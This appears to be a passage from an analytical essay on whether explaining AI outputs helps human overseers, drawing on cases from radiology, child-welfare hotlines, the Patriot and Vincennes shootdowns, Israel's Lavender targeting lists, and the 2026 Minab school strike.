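The lung specialists zoomed in on each of the AI's marks and scrolled through the neighbouring slices, since a blood vessel continues from one slice to the next while a nodule ends abruptly. One doctor, puzzled by three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. After such checks, the specialists were more certain than before they saw the AI's results. They came to depend on the tool. When it stopped working one afternoon, a radiologist put the case aside and phoned a technician before reluctantly finishing without it.

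The breast specialists each saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes per patient. After years of what they considered false alarms, they believed the marks were rarely worth checking. The bone specialists' AI might give an age of "11 years 8 months", but they matched X-rays to standard images one year apart, so they had no way to check the extra months. They also couldn't tell which bones had influenced the result.

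Much of this pattern is explained by how hard the AI's output is to check. A mark on a CT scan comes without a reason, but it shows the doctor where to look, and the scan contains enough detail to make looking worthwhile. A bone age is only a number, so it doesn't show the doctor where to look. Existing software could have shown which parts of the X-ray mattered most to the bone-age AI, but the hospital had not installed it. The software would have answered the doctors' question, though they might still have been unable to judge whether the AI's answer was right.

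The study has no data on what happened to patients, so it can't show which department used its AI best. The lung specialists may have persuaded themselves to accept some of the AI's mistakes, and the breast specialists may have been right to ignore most of its marks. In one case, a radiologist had asked for more images of an area that the AI had left unmarked, and a colleague judged from the new images that the area was harmless. Following the AI's result might have spared that patient a second visit, but nobody can be sure without long-term follow-up.

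The hospital's head of AI research thought that doctors would accept an unexplained result if the tool performed well. The fieldwork contradicts this, because doctors still wondered why the AI disagreed with them despite its good published results. This finding does not refute London's argument that tested accuracy can be enough, since that argument concerns what is best for patients rather than what doctors find convincing.

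### Child-welfare hotlines

Hospitals rarely find out when an AI's advice was wrong, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to identify wrong advice on child-welfare calls. Workers on the county's hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. A program gives them a risk score based on the family's records. For some families, the program had miscalculated inputs about earlier contact with child-welfare services, so workers unknowingly received wrong scores.

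*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to study how workers responded to wrong scores. Workers changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they followed the score less often when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

The workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the scores. A worker who never looked at the score but made the right decision on 80% of calls would agree with 80% of correct recommendations and only 20% of wrong ones, which would look like skill at detecting errors. The real workers did use the score, but they may have resisted its mistakes similarly, by giving weight to a judgement they had formed without it.

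The workers could make this judgement because they had other evidence. They had heard the caller's account, and they could look up the correct family history in the county's data systems, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the research. They also had the authority to act on what they found. They didn't need an explanation to catch these errors one at a time, but a list of the score's inputs might have revealed the underlying fault much sooner. For example, a worker who saw "no earlier reports" next to a file containing four would have had good reason to call the software team.

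Access to the records helped because the error was in the inputs. If the program had used the right history but given it too much weight, the worker would have found nothing to correct in the file. So the result may not apply to a poorly trained classifier with accurate inputs.

Two later trials tested whether such scores improve children's lives. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 observations in which child-protection workers had an algorithm's help with some decisions but not others. With the algorithm, hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and workers focused more of their investigations on children at higher risk of harm. Black children also came under less surveillance. Admissions are a good measure because they don't depend on whether a child-protection worker decides to open a case. But they are uncommon, so the true reduction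 could be much larger or smaller than 21%.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports the other trial, which covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a risk score alongside the usual records arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Fewer reports are weaker evidence of reduced harm than fewer injuries, because moving a child to a foster home also changes who can report a problem.

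Both trials compared having a score with not having one, so they did not test the value of explanations. But their results are hard to reconcile with the view that giving people a score to weigh against their own evidence makes decisions worse. Hotline workers have such evidence, whereas a missile crew may have only the system's display and a minute to act.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them by their flight path and other characteristics. Its software then used criteria that people had programmed, rather than weights learned by a neural network, so an engineer could in principle have read them, but a crew could not do so during an attack.

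The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March, a Tornado bomber returning from Iraq had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles, and its software also checked for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent matched these criteria.

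The battery sent a radio query, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its transponder had lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery crew's screen showed the Tornado as a missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the aircraft.

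The British board of inquiry identified eight contributory factors, including the broad criteria and the crew's training. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, fire early and "trust the Patriot system", and had practised on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited. American investigators put more weight on the aircraft, blaming its failed transponder for the misidentification, and concluded that the crew had followed their procedures (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

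Based on the inquiry's findings, a faithful explanation would have correctly stated that the track was descending towards the battery and had not answered the encrypted query, and that a reply would have prevented the missile label. The crew already knew about the missing reply. The explanation could have helped only by prompting them to ask someone else whether a friendly aircraft was nearby. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board considered that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

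Less is public about the second shootdown. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre mistook an American F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary did not explain the misidentification.

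The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a likely cause in *Machine Failing* (2024). When nearby Patriot radars tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". If that happened here, the units were not making independent observations, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

A Defense Science Board review for the Pentagon (2005) examined 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions and Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The two mistaken shootdowns amount to roughly one for every 20,000 flights, or 0.005%. But they were also two of the eleven targets at which Patriots fired, or 18%. That share is high because real threats were as rare as in the earlier radar example.

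The crews' trust in the software also had benefits. The board judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the nine missiles caused any damage. The board considered the largely automatic procedure suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control. It also recommended fixing the identification equipment, which had performed badly in many earlier exercises, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

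Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the Army's head of air defence was worried about his crews' "unwarranted trust in automation". Ding thinks the deeper cause was a development process that consulted operators too late to change the design. The Army had discovered in testing that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but had neither fixed the problem nor covered it in operators' training. The crew that shot down the Tornado therefore lacked a simple fact about the system's reliability. They could have learned it in advance, when they had time to think about it, and would not have needed an explanation of any particular track.

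### What the Aegis system displayed on the Vincennes

The USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, had accurate data about the aircraft it shot down on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air passenger jet took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighter jets also used. The ship fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, combined radar data and other information on the crew's screens. In a review attached to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that this was a matter for human judgement. In some retellings, Aegis is nevertheless blamed for identifying the airliner as an F-14 fighter.

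| | What the crew reported | What the investigations found |
|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | F-14 fighter | Airbus airliner |
| Identification code | A military code that Iranian F-14s used | The airliner was not sending it |
| Height shortly before firing | Falling from about 11,000 feet | Rising, and above 13,000 feet at firing |

The mistaken code may have come from a military aircraft near Bandar Abbas. An operator had aimed the identification equipment at the airport area, and its range setting did not automatically follow the airliner, so it could have picked up the other aircraft after the airliner had left. An operator who saw the code would have had to remember this limitation to realise that the code might not be the airliner's.

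The mistake about height is harder to explain. The captain received correct figures until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then an officer began to report that it was descending, and three others supported him, perhaps not independently. Aegis had recorded accurate heights throughout, but it did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. According to Ding, operators had to compare figures from different moments in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. In the 1970s, an engineer at RCA, the company that built the system, had argued furiously but unsuccessfully for an indicator of the rate of change.

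Researchers have proposed several reasons for the false reports. Under stress, the crew may have seen what they expected to see in an attack. They may have mistaken the airliner's shrinking distance for its height. Or Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American jet landing on a distant aircraft carrier. A crew member who entered the old number would then have received the correct height for the wrong aircraft. Ding considers this reconstruction possible but not established.

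So the display may have misled the crew even though the data were found to be accurate. Wood may also be right that the disaster came from failed teamwork, because a display that makes people do arithmetic during a gun battle gives a team more chances to fail.

Even a perfect display might not have saved the airliner. Crowe thought the height reports were probably not decisive, since only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first of them and the decision to fire. An unidentified aircraft was heading for the ship from a military airfield and not responding to its warnings, and the captain had less than five minutes to act. Crowe was defending a decision by his own forces, and he blamed Iran for most of the tragedy. But he also recommended that the ship's large screens show the words "ascending" or "descending", and that engineers redesign the displays to separate crucial information from other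 data.

The Vincennes is a poor example of the danger of opaque classifiers, because no classifier told the crew that the airliner was hostile. They needed a clearer view of the evidence more than a reason for a recommendation. An arrow pointing upwards would have shown them at a glance that the airliner was climbing, whereas a written explanation would have given them more to read.

### Lavender and the 20-second approvals

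In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published the best-known allegation that soldiers approve an AI's targets without checking them. Six Israeli intelligence officers told them about Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the main check was reportedly that the target was a man. The officers said the army approved use of the lists after checking a sample and finding that about 10% of the names were wrong.

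The Israeli military disputes this account. It told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts may describe parts of the same process, in which analysts were supposed to do checks that some officers skipped. No public inquiry has released records that would settle the dispute, such as logs of how long officers kept each file open. The replica targeting experiment with Israeli personnel found no automation bias, but it can't show what other officers did under wartime pressure.

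Twenty seconds can be enough for a check. The Siemens factory workers spent about five seconds on each picture and were highly accurate with heatmaps. But they could see whether a component was missing, while an officer who checks only a target's sex can't see whether the target is a militant. If 100 of 1,000 marked people are not militants, and 10 of those 100 are women, checking each target's sex would remove 10 mistakes and leave 90.

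If the officers' account is accurate, a better explanation would probably have changed little. They said nobody required them to find out why the system had chosen a person or to look at the intelligence behind the choice. Approving 37,000 people as targets at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, while ten minutes each would take nearly 6,200. An explanation can make a check quicker, but commanders still have to give officers time to do it and expect them to reject some targets.

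### The Minab school strike

The most recent case is a missile strike in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and much about it remains secret. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school there. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children.

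President Trump publicly blamed Iran, but PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, reports that the US military knew within hours that it was responsible, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. Erfan's headline, which rests on a Bloomberg investigation, is also stronger than the evidence. Officials involved in the unreleased review told Bloomberg of several causes, citing flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that press accounts also mentioned ignored warnings.

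The AI in question is Maven, a targeting system from Palantir. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision.

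No official findings are public. The military began an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reported in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* that a separate intelligence review had been delayed. On 13 July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were demanding the investigation's findings. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

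Without the findings, it is impossible to say whether this was overreliance. Maven may have proposed the school as a target, or it may have passed on an entry that people had made years earlier. It may also have sped up the work so much that analysts skipped a check they would once have made. Opacity could have mattered if Maven proposed the target, but a fully transparent system would also have passed on the old entry.

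An explanation could even have repeated the mistake. If an old record listed the site as military, a faithful explanation would have cited that record as the reason for the recommendation. The date of the latest satellite image would have been more useful, because an analyst who saw that it was years old could have asked for a new one. However, the analyst might not have had time to do so. Newsweek reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.
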